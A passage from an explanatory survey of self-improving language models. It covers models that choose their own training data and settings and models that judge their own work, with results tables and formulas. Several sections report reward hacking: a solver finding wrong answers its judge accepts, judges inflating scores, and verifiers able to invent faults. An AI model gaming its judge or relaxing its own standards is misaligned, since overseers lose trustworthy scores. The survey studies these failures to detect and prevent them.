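
The comparison with random choice is a little unfair, because that version also trained on every remaining pseudo-label, right or wrong, while CARE left out the doubtful ones. When the researchers trained only on the randomly chosen true answers and ignored the other 80% of the problems, the results improved, so in that experiment adding the model's own majority answers had made the results worse.

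## Experiments in which models choose their training data and settings

In TTRL, people choose the practice problems and settings, but in other experiments the model writes its own training text, picks its practice problems or sets its learning rate. Most of these experiments also base the reward on something outside the model, either known answers or a program that measures the result. A confident wrong answer then gets no reward, but people have to supply the answers or the program.

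### One passage through SEAL's two loops

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes a self-edit, text that determines how its weights will change. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to learn the facts in a short passage and later answer questions about them without seeing the passage.

Suppose the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction. The inner loop tests one self-edit:

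1. The model reads the passage and lists its implications. One line might be that work on the bridge began in about 1924.
2. A training program trains a copy of the model, through a low-rank adapter, on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage, such as when construction began, without access to the text.
4. GPT-4.1 compares the answers with the correct ones. The share of right answers is the self-edit's score.

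The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five for the bridge passage, and each goes through the inner loop three times because training results vary by chance. If their average scores are 20%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the program keeps the self-edit that scored 80%. It does the same for 49 other passages, then trains the original model to produce the 50 winning self-edits when given the matching passages. The copies are not used again. Zweiger and colleagues ran two such rounds. They had also tried GRPO, but found the training unstable.

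Each trial trains and tests a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of 750 trials (50 × 5 × 3) took about six hours on two H100 graphics processors.

The model controlled only the text of the self-edit. People wrote the instruction, tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the text, and supplied the questions and their answers.

### Results on questions and puzzles

The final test used 974 questions about 200 new passages. The model learned the passages either one at a time, starting over for each, or all in one training run.

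| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing it could recall. When the model trained on one passage at a time, adding implications it had written itself raised its score by 6.2 points, and learning to write better ones raised it by another 7.3. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 in this single-passage setting is about seven questions, which could be luck.

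Rewording the instruction improved results as much as the reinforcement learning behind SEAL's main result. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model, before any SEAL training, to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, it reached 49.4%, more than SEAL's main result. Asking for a "long list" of implications gave 49.3%. Two rounds of SEAL training still improved the results with all five instructions they tried, by 2.5 to 11.4 points, and the best combination of instruction and training reached 55.6%.

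In a second experiment, the self-edit contained settings instead of text. The tasks were puzzles from ARC, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the model must apply it to a new grid. Llama-3.2-1B could turn on or off four kinds of extra training examples, such as rotated or resized grids. It also set the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and chose whether to learn from all the text or only from the answers. The reward was 1 if the trained copy solved the puzzle.

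After the model practiced on 11 puzzles, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution on eight others. Without that practice the figure was 20%, and without any weight training the model solved none. With settings designed by people, it solved all eight, but Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that were solvable with good settings, so these results are weak evidence about performance on ARC as a whole. The same human settings worked for every puzzle, so the model may have learned one good configuration rather than how to fit the settings to each puzzle.

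SEAL does not protect earlier knowledge. In one test, the model learned a series of passages and kept the weight changes from each self-edit. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually as edits accumulated but did not collapse. The systems with separate adapters described earlier avoid this problem by freezing old modules, while SEAL's edits all change the same weights.

### Picking practice problems for a target

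A model facing a hard examination could also practise on existing problems that resemble it. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) call a selection of such problems a test-time curriculum. Their system starts with the target questions, without answers, and a collection of about 265,000 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, each with a way to check solutions.

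The system represents every problem by the numbers in the model's last layer after reading it. A selection formula then looks for problems that are informative about the targets while avoiding near-duplicates. The model trains on the selected problems with GRPO, and the checkers supply the reward. The researchers compared this with the same training on 1,000 problems drawn at random. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

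| Model | Before training | 1,000 random problems | 1,000 selected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.3% | 46.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.5% | 29.8% | 31.8% |

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on checked problems of any kind, and selecting the problems added 2 to 4 points. Random problems did better than selected ones in a few cases, including the 4-billion-weight model on AIME 2025. All scores are somewhat too high, because Hübotter and colleagues report the best average reached during training.

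The curriculum seems to do more than make Qwen3-8B give its most likely answers more often. The share of AIME 2025 problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 40% to 62%. Giving the same answers more often would tend to lower this share, because the eight attempts would become more alike.

The researchers' term "self-curated" overstates the model's role. The model's internal representations determine which problems count as similar, but people wrote the selection formula and assembled the collection. The model makes no decision like the one in Agentic-TTT, where the model picks a training method.

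### Training on a single problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one open problem at a time. Their method, TTT-Discover, needs only one excellent solution, so it doesn't matter if the model's average attempt is poor or if the model gets worse at everything else.

The model, gpt-oss-120b, writes programs, and an outside program scores them. For a kernel, the score depends on its running time. A run has 50 rounds of 512 attempts, or 25,600 in all, and costs about $500. The attempts in each round form eight groups of 64, and each group starts from a solution stored earlier. The system picks the starting solutions by the value

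*Q* + *cP*√(1 + *T*) / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the best score reached from that solution so far, *P* is higher for solutions with higher scores, *n* counts how often the search has built on the solution or its descendants, *T* is the total number of such steps, and *c* sets how much the search explores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine averages over a family of agents, whereas this rule considers only the best result.

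The update also favours the best result. If attempt *i* has score *R*ᵢ, its advantage, leaving out a penalty for moving away from the original model, is

*A*ᵢ = exp(β*R*ᵢ) / average of exp(β*R*) − 1

If four attempts score 0, 0, 1 and 2, subtracting the average score, as in the simple form of GRPO, gives advantages of −0.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25. With β set to 1, the new formula gives −0.67, −0.67, −0.10 and 1.44. The third attempt scored above average, but the update makes it slightly less probable because the fourth scored much higher. A larger β favors the highest-scoring attempts more strongly, and the system adjusts β during the run.

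TTT-Discover set records on almost every problem that Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried. Its kernel for a calculation used in protein structure prediction ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 processor, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. It also improved a bound in a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. With the same model and computing budget, it outperformed ThetaEvolve, another method that combines search with training.

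### Why an external score matters

With an external score, the sharpening formula from the previous section multiplies the odds of the correct answer instead of the most common one. In the earlier example, 4 of 64 solutions were correct. With the same penalty strength of 1, their share would rise from 6.25% to 15.3% after one round, 33.0% after two and 57.2% after three, whereas three rounds of voting reduced it to 0.7%.

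Training can therefore amplify a rare success instead of erasing it, but only if the model has a success to begin with. If a model finds the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 will contain it less than 1% of the time. A graded score helps because it gives a slightly faster kernel a higher reward, long before the model writes a record-breaking one. TTT-Discover is restricted to problems with such scores.

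Discovery problems suit this approach because good solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One task in *CURIO* (2026), another method for training on single problems, is to pack 26 circles to maximize the sum of their radii. The model submits a program, a sandbox runs it, and a scoring program returns the sum. An arrangement that breaks the rules scores zero, regardless of the model's own assessment.

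Many useful tasks have no such scorer. Even SEAL needs questions and answers for every passage, so it can't train on ordinary documents that lack them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, but the quality of the reward would then depend on the model again.

### SIA and the choice between harness and weights

In *SIA*, which Hexo Labs published in May 2026, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to change both the harness and the weights of a task agent based on gpt-oss-120b. After each run, Claude read the agent's records and either rewrote the harness or started reinforcement learning on the weights, for which it also chose the method. People fixed the tasks and the scoring programs. In all three reported experiments, Claude first improved the harness until progress stalled and then trained the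 weights.

| Task | First agent | Best after harness changes | After weight changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Kernel running time, in microseconds | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Cleaning up noisy gene data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

These results do not show that weight changes were necessary. The weight phase followed the harness phase and used extra computation, and no version changed only the weights. In the legal task, the training runs scored the model's programs on the test cases, so 70.1% is not a held-out result. The improvement on gene data came from a step that sets negative values to zero and rounds the rest to whole numbers. The harness search never found this step, but an engineer could have added it to the harness with two lines of code.

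Hebbar and colleagues also note that the harness and the weights in their design both adapt to the same scoring program and to each other, so the pair may score well but fail once either part changes.

### Comparing harness and weight changes at similar cost

In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparisons. Their system alternated between training small Qwen3.5 models on their own correct attempts and having Claude Opus 4.7 search for a better harness. The data and scoring rules stayed fixed.

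| What changes | Questions answered by searching Wikipedia | Competition mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3% | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| Weights only | 38.3% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
| Prompts and weights | 35.3% | 17.9% | 25.7% |
| Whole harness and weights | 48.3% | 24.8% | 29.8% |

Whether it was better to edit the harness or train the weights depended on the task. On the Wikipedia questions, the first harness returned only one short passage per search. A better harness raised the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the answer from 27% to 61%, and matched the accuracy of weight training with about 6% as many attempts. In mathematics, the untrained model ran out of space on 96% of its solutions. Harness edits barely changed this, while weight training reduced it to 31%.

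Each single-part version received about as much computation as the combined system spent on that part, so the combined system had roughly the sum of their budgets. In a fairer comparison, one long period of training followed by one long harness search received both full budgets and reached 43.0% on the Wikipedia questions and 15.6% in mathematics. Alternating between training and harness search in short phases passed those scores with 29% and 49% as many attempts, respectively, so the advantage of combining the two does not come only from extra computation. But the count of attempts excludes the cost of running Claude, and Kim and colleagues report each run's best score on the test set, which inflates every version's results.

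Alternation can also make performance much worse. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write harnesses and another to do simulated household tasks, in separate long phases. Success rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 31.5% over the next three stages. To find out why, they tested an earlier and a later version of the task model with and without the same saved harness. The earlier version scored 82.5% without the harness and 78.5% with it, while the later one scored 48.0% and 31.0%. The task model had become worse, and the unchanged harness had also become a worse fit for it. When they trained both models on the outcome of the same attempts, success reached 97.0%, compared with 90.5% when they froze the harness writer.

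### Adapting in context or in weights

An agent can also adapt by keeping records of its earlier attempts in its prompt. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared this with weight training. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in each of four settings: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent attempted the 109 tasks in five different orders. Each task was scored before the agent could learn from it, so the results measure how well lessons carried over from earlier tasks.

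| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 28.8% |
| GRPO on the weights | 37.0% |
| Successful attempts kept in context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

All four versions made 32 attempts per task, so they had the same amount of experience. Keeping records added 20.6 points, weight training added 8.2, and combining the two added only 2.2 over records alone. That last gain is uncertain because the combination beat records alone in just 13 or 14 of 20 comparisons. When the agent also kept records of failed attempts and stopped adding records once the space was full, weight training with GRPO added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 comparisons, but the final score was lower.

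Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that giving the methods equal experience does not equalize their computation. GRPO makes eight weight updates per task, while the records can lengthen every prompt by up to about 76,000 tokens. Weight training may compare more favorably over longer periods, because the space for records fills up, while weights take up no space in the prompt. On the database, which had the longest series of tasks, weight training alone did about as well as the best set of records.

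The two forms of adaptation also changed the agent's behaviour differently. With records in its prompt, the agent spent less time exploring familiar surroundings, but it also began submitting database queries without testing them first. Adding GRPO brought back many of these tests. The study did not examine whether testing the queries caused the higher scores.

### Whether the agent changes the learning algorithm

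In all these experiments, people wrote the rules that turn a reward into new weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but SEAL only produces data and settings for a fixed update method. The model can therefore influence each weight update but can't replace the formula that calculates it.

SIA goes further by letting Claude choose among several formulas. Claude used three published methods: PPO (an older relative of GRPO) for the legal task, TTT-Discover's update for kernels, and GRPO for gene data. Hebbar and colleagues did not run the tasks with a single default method, so it is unclear whether choosing helped.

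In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues used an outer search to discover a new update rule. A separate neural network determined how game-playing agents should update their predictions and choices. The search trained many agents in many environments and adjusted this network so that agents learning by its rule would earn more reward. The resulting rule beat human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and also did well on benchmarks that were not part of the search. People designed the search, and the agents had no part in designing the rule.

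### Training a copy, another model or itself

The systems differ in which model directs the change and which one receives it:

| System | What directs the change | Whose weights change |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | The model's self-edits | A temporary copy's, then the model's own |
| Test-time curriculum | A fixed formula using the model's representations | The model's own |
| TTT-Discover | A fixed program using the model's attempts | The model's own, for one problem |
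| SIA | Claude | A different model's |

SEAL comes closest to a model that trains itself, since the same model writes the training text and learns from it. But its results do not show that a model is an especially good teacher for itself. Text written by GPT-4.1 worked better than the untrained model's own text when training used one passage at a time, and slightly worse when it used 200 passages together. Zweiger and colleagues note that a separate teacher model could write the self-edits and learn from the student's progress. Such a teacher might do better, but they did not test one.

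In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion weights to rewrite its own instructions. The reward for each edit was the change in score, so an edit that raised accuracy from 30% to 60% earned 0.3, while one that lowered it from 80% to 70% earned −0.1, despite the higher final score. On database questions, the model scored 57.2% with its original instructions, 62.2% after rewriting them without this training and 67.3% after rewriting them with it. With instructions rewritten by GPT-5, it scored 65.2%. The trained model could also improve instructions for other models without further training.

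Testing a self-edit on a copy protects the original model but measures only that edit's effect, because each trial starts from the same weights. A model that keeps training itself also carries the effects of its earlier edits, and the gradual forgetting appeared only when edits accumulated in a single model. A self-edit that helped one version may not help the next, so SEAL has to run new trials whenever the model changes.

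## Experiments in which models judge their own work

No answer key or scoring program exists for helpful explanations or research reports, so researchers often have a model judge them. If the judge is the model being trained, every update to its weights changes both its work and its scoring standard. The model can then raise its score by relaxing the standard, and much of the research is about detecting this.

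### Self-rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B on its own verdicts. They prepared it with 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of scoring, which they kept only where the scores agreed with human rankings. Each round of self-training then had five steps:

1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new questions.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each question.
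3. It scores each answer out of 5, three times, and a program averages the scores. The rubric gives points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, unless they tie.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the better-scored answer more probable relative to the other.

People set the rubric, the training method and the number of rounds. They also used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare snapshots of the model being trained and determine when to stop each round. Training changed only the model's weights, but the model used those same weights to score its own work, so its judging changed too.

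### Direct preference optimisation on one pair

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen reference, usually a copy from the start of the round. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, write out its loss. With *w* for the winning answer and *l* for the losing one, it is

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)] − β ln[π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)])

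where π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the reference's probability for it, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). The constant β controls how strongly a change in probability counts. Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.1.

Suppose four answers have average scores of 4.3, 3.7, 3.3 and 2.0. The pair consists of the first and the last. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693. Now suppose training makes the winning answer 100 times as probable and the losing one 100 times less probable. Then

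0.1 × ln 100 − 0.1 × ln(1/100) ≈ 0.92

σ(0.92) ≈ 0.715

loss = −ln 0.715 ≈ 0.335

A factor of 100 is a modest change, because over an answer of 300 tokens it amounts to about 1.5% per token.

The loss uses the order of the scores but not their size, so a pair with scores of 4.3 and 4.2 has the same effect as one with scores of 4.3 and 2.0. The formula also has no term for whether the winning answer is true.

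### Three rounds of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues count the initial training on human examples as the first round, so the table covers two rounds of self-training. The win rate is the share of 805 questions on which GPT-4 rated the model's answer above GPT-4 Turbo's. Agreement is the share of answer pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people did.

| Round | Win rate | Agreement with people |
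|---|---|---|
| 1 (human examples only) | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The judge improved although self-training added no new examples of judging, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better also follows a rubric better. Most of the improvement came from the human-based scoring examples, which raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, while self-training added another 3 points. The wording of the rubric had an even larger effect, as a different description of the five-point scale lowered agreement from 65.1% to 26.6%.

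The answers also became 2.3 times as long between the first and third rounds, which may have raised the scores GPT-4 gave them. In a blind comparison on 50 questions, the researchers preferred the later models too, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The models did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues found a reason to doubt the labels that a model gives its own answers. A model trained with DPO states a preference when it judges two answers, but it also has an implicit preference for whichever answer has gained more probability relative to the reference model. In Mistral-7B, a smaller model, the two preferences disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs over three rounds, about the rate expected by chance. They disagreed almost as often on pairs that the model had just trained on.

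The remedy trains the model so that its two preferences match, and uses only the pairs on which they agree. It improved answers more than ordinary self-rewarding did. The two preferences can still agree on a wrong verdict, because both come from the same weights and can contain the same error.

### Judging the judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a method that trains a model to judge answers as well as write them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each question and judges each one 11 times. For the answer with the most varied scores, the model acts as a meta-judge, comparing its own judgments two at a time and picking the more accurate one. The judgments that do best and worst in these comparisons form a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO). The researchers trained both answering and judging for two rounds, then only answering for two more.

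To correct for length, the program also chose the shortest answer among those with nearly the top score as the winner, and the longest among those with nearly the lowest score as the loser. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% after four rounds. Self-rewarding with the same length correction reached 35.5%, so training the judge added about 4 points.

The judge also began to score more generously. Successive versions scored answers from the original, untrained model. The average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 after two rounds, even though the answers came from the same model each time. The meta-judge was the likely cause. It chose the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, and training then made high scores more likely.

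DPO can tolerate some inflation because it uses only the order of the scores, but inflation becomes a problem when most answers score close to 5 and their order depends on tiny differences. The meta-judge increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first in its prompt, which the researchers say hindered progress in the third round. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

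### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Self-judging is more likely to succeed where a model can check answers more reliably than it can produce them. Long mathematical solutions are hard to judge because one wrong line can spoil an otherwise sound argument. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore had models judge single steps. The model writes six candidates for each next step and compares them in pairs. The candidate that wins the most comparisons becomes the next step, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best candidate to the worst.

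These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, after preparation on worked solutions and judging examples and then after three rounds of self-training:

| Model and method | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, whole answers judged | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion weights, single steps judged | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72 billion weights, whole answers judged | 57.1% | 55.8% |
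| 72 billion weights, single steps judged | 55.9% | 60.6% |

Judging steps worked better in both models, but the averages overstate the evidence. About four-fifths of the larger model's average gain comes from eight additional problems solved in two small competition sets. Its score on the much broader MATH benchmark rose by only one point. The loop also relied on an outside model, OpenAI's o1, to prepare the judging examples.

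Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, chose tasks with a clearer gap in difficulty between solving and checking. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (7 × 3) − 2. The model has to search for this solution but can check it with two operations. Reinforcement learning changed only the solver, Qwen 2.5 7B, while a frozen copy of the same model marked each solution right or wrong.

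The solver could exploit even this easy check. The researchers tried four prompts for the judge, and with three of them the solver eventually found wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose above its true score. With the most explicit prompt, training worked about as well as with a program that checked the arithmetic, and both improved performance by about 20%.

One model wrote practice problems in integral calculus, solved them and judged its own solutions. It reached 43% on the qualifying test of a university integration contest, an 8% improvement. A model can also learn from a judge that is worse at solving the problems. GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the test, supplied the rewards for a model that rose from 50% to 67%. Because the judges never changed, these experiments show that a model can learn from its own judgments, but not that it can safely change how it makes them.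 Preliminary results from He and colleagues, whose work on majority-vote rewards appears above, suggest that rewards from self-verification avoid the usual collapse on tasks of this kind.

### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Researchers test for it by presenting the same two answers in both orders. If a judge picks the same position both times, its verdicts are inconsistent. A judge choosing at random would do this on half of the pairs.

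Some recent models contradict themselves at least as often as they would if they chose at random. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that had to choose a winner contradicted themselves at rates ranging from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In one data set from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of pairs.

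Other tests found less position bias. It had almost disappeared from the 2026 language models tested in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. However, size and recency do not guarantee low bias. When judging summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second position, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. Results may differ between studies partly because of the answers being compared, since order has more influence when two answers are about equally good.

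Length bias has been more persistent. All five 2026 language models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* favoured wordier answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with people in several languages. When people called a tie but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. However, two small models favoured length slightly less than people did.

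Self-preference is harder to measure, since a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that separate bias from real differences in quality by using tasks with checkable answers or adjusting for quality. Every judge of text and images in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) favoured its own outputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro relatively strongly and GPT-4o only slightly. Some also favoured other models from the same family, so having one of those models judge instead may not remove the bias.

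Researchers usually correct for position bias by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and treating contradictory verdicts as ties. Meta-rewarding also weighted wins by position. If judgments in the first position won 60 of 100 comparisons, a win from there counted 0.4 and a win from the second position 0.6. The bias still grew during training. To correct for length bias, Zhou and colleagues lower the judge's preference for a response by a penalty for each extra unit of text. Such corrections address biases that researchers already know how to measure, but a model can learn to exploit others during training.

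### Training a judge under a fixed rubric

An agent can change its evaluation criteria by improving its judge, rewriting its rubric or changing its acceptance rule. Similarly, a teacher might learn to spot more errors under the same marking scheme, rewrite the scheme or move the pass mark.

The mathematics model of Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, is an example of a better judge. Its task was to write proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check directly. Mathematicians first graded proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatally flawed. The researchers trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the grade. If the expert's grade is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the reward for a correctly formatted reply is

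*R* = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A verifier can still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses as well, trained a meta-verifier on those grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier was also used to measure that quality, so part of the rise could reflect its errors.

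The proof writer learned to assess its own work as well. After each proof, it wrote an analysis and a grade. Apart from the format check, its reward was

0.76 × (verifier's grade) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own grade) × (quality of its analysis)

Suppose the verifier gives a proof a score of 0.5. If the model that wrote the proof gives it full marks, its reward is at most 0.38 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.50. If it scores the proof 0.5 and explains the fault properly, its reward is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. Accurate self-assessment therefore raises the reward, though a complete proof with an accurate assessment receives a higher reward of 1.

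Training alternated between the writer and the verifier, and from the second cycle the verifier started from weights that combined both skills. As proofs became harder to grade, the system began to label them itself. It produced many analyses of each proof and used the meta-verifier to discard unfounded objections. A proof received the lowest grade in its analyses if enough of the analyses with that grade survived, or a 1 if no valid objection remained. In the last two cycles, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

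People kept the rubrics fixed and checked samples of the automatic labels, which agreed well with expert judgment. Mathematicians also assessed the final proofs and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results are strong evidence that the proofs had improved, because they do not depend on the verifier. The system generated and checked many proofs for each competition problem, so the scores do not measure its performance on a single attempt.

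### Rewriting the rubric

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as training proceeds. Once all the attempts at a task satisfy a criterion, it gives GRPO no further training signal. *RARE* (2026) tracked the initial criteria during training and found that a growing share had reached this point. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes this decline in usefulness as inevitable.

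*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research agent whose rubric changed during training. A rubric generator compared the agent's current answers with one another and wrote criteria that distinguished them. The original rubric did not mention code because nobody had expected it. When the agent started to include irrelevant Python code in its answers, new criteria penalised the code, and it became less common.

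*RARE* reports the cleanest test of a rewritten rubric. At the first revision for each of three styles of video, the researchers made two copies of the model from the same checkpoint and trained one with the old rubric and the other with the new one, for 20 further updates on the same data in the same order. Only the rubric differed, so it caused any difference in the final scores. The copy with the new rubric scored higher in every style.

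In *EvoRubric* (2026), a single model learned to answer questions and to write new criteria for judging answers. Its reward for a criterion depended on whether the criterion was valid, whether it separated good answers from bad ones, and whether it agreed with other criteria. Without such limits, a model could write criteria that its answers already met. People therefore kept a set of base criteria, the grader, and the model that checked new criteria in place throughout. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that updating the rubric and the model together could create feedback loops and gradually change what the criteria reward.

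### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that rewrites both the agents that do a task and the agents that judge them. The system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and keeps an archive of programs, each containing task agents, evaluators and a meta agent. The meta agent can edit all of them, including the evaluators' grading instructions. The researchers fixed in advance the language models, the data, the surrounding search program and the rule for replacing an evaluator.

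The search runs in epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores every task agent, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, new evaluators compete on an anchor, a fixed set of items with human labels or objective results. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it has the highest cautious estimate of accuracy on the anchor. This estimate is the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, given the evaluator's counts of right and wrong verdicts and assuming that all accuracies were equally likely beforehand. A lucky start is therefore not enough to win. An evaluator with 9 right out of 10 has an estimate of about 0.64, below the 0.73 or so of one with 80 right out of 100.

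After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one and rescores agents as needed. Otherwise, a mediocre agent could keep a high rank that it got from a lenient judge. When the researchers left the old scores in place, the ranking of agents barely changed.

For coding, the search already had tests, and the evolving evaluator was a code reviewer that gave a second opinion. On held-out tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, the best agent passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator and 68.8% for the unmodified model at the same reasoning effort. On Polyglot, the lead was smaller, at 71.7% to 69.9%. These gains are credible because the tests, not the reviewer, determined the final scores.

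The results for writing scientific papers are harder to interpret. A panel of four model reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by the evolved writer and 21.8% of those by the comparison system, after searches that used about the same resources. But one of the reviewers came from the same search as the writer, and no people read the papers. The reviewers also disagreed widely, accepting between 5% and 86% of the papers by the best writer found.

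For olympiad proofs, the agent's evolved grader matched human grades better than the fixed graders did. On a panel that included the evolved grader, the best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a prover designed by people averaged 4.07, a difference well within the uncertainty. The lead disappeared when the evolved grader was removed from the panel, with averages of 4.03 and 4.08.

Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct self-preference. A reviewer from the comparison search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Each time the system replaced its reviewer, it collected AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and was right about 80% of the human-labelled papers. Similar rates are fair only if the AI-written and human papers are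 equally good, which nobody checked. The reward also counted accepting any of the collected papers as a mistake, even if the paper deserved acceptance.

### Changing the acceptance rule

Examples of agents that change their own acceptance rule are much rarer. ZayxShawn's experiment shows what such a change can do, although people made the change. The proposer and the task stayed the same. In the agent with three billion parameters, keeping every edit that raised the score improved accuracy by an average of 54 points, with a standard deviation of 30 between runs. ZayxShawn's stricter test improved it by 74 points, with a standard deviation of only 4. The gains were this large because the runs began with a deliberately harmful instruction. When there was less room for improvement, the stricter test did worse, gaining 14 points compared with 18 for the simple rule.

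The nearest case of an agent doing this itself is *Organon* (2026), in which an agent revises its own search procedure for scientific and programming problems. In one run, after 20 attempts without progress, it stopped concentrating on the leading candidate and found a better solution by choosing more widely and combining earlier solutions. The agent changed which candidates it would build on, much as some hyperagents rewrote the rule for choosing parents, but it did not change the score that defined a better solution.

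Wang and colleagues point out in their theory of self-modifying learners that letting an agent choose its approval rule adds another choice that can overfit to limited data. For this reason, designers often prevent the agent from changing the rule. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), the meta agent can edit its own prompt and procedure but not the acceptance program. That program rejects a change if the score on either of two task sets falls by more than 0.03, or if the cost rises by more than half. A person reviews any gain above 0.3, which is sensible because a sudden large gain may come from a fault in the test.

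### Better work, a laxer judge or more convincing errors

When the agent and its judge both change, a rising score has several possible explanations. The work may be better, the judge may have become laxer, or the agent may have learned to make errors that the judge does not notice. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part at a time:

| Comparison | What a higher score suggests |
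|---|---|
| Old answers, new judge | The judge is laxer, unless the old one was too strict |
| New answers, old judge | The answers are better or more convincing |
| New answers, independent correct answers | The answers are better |

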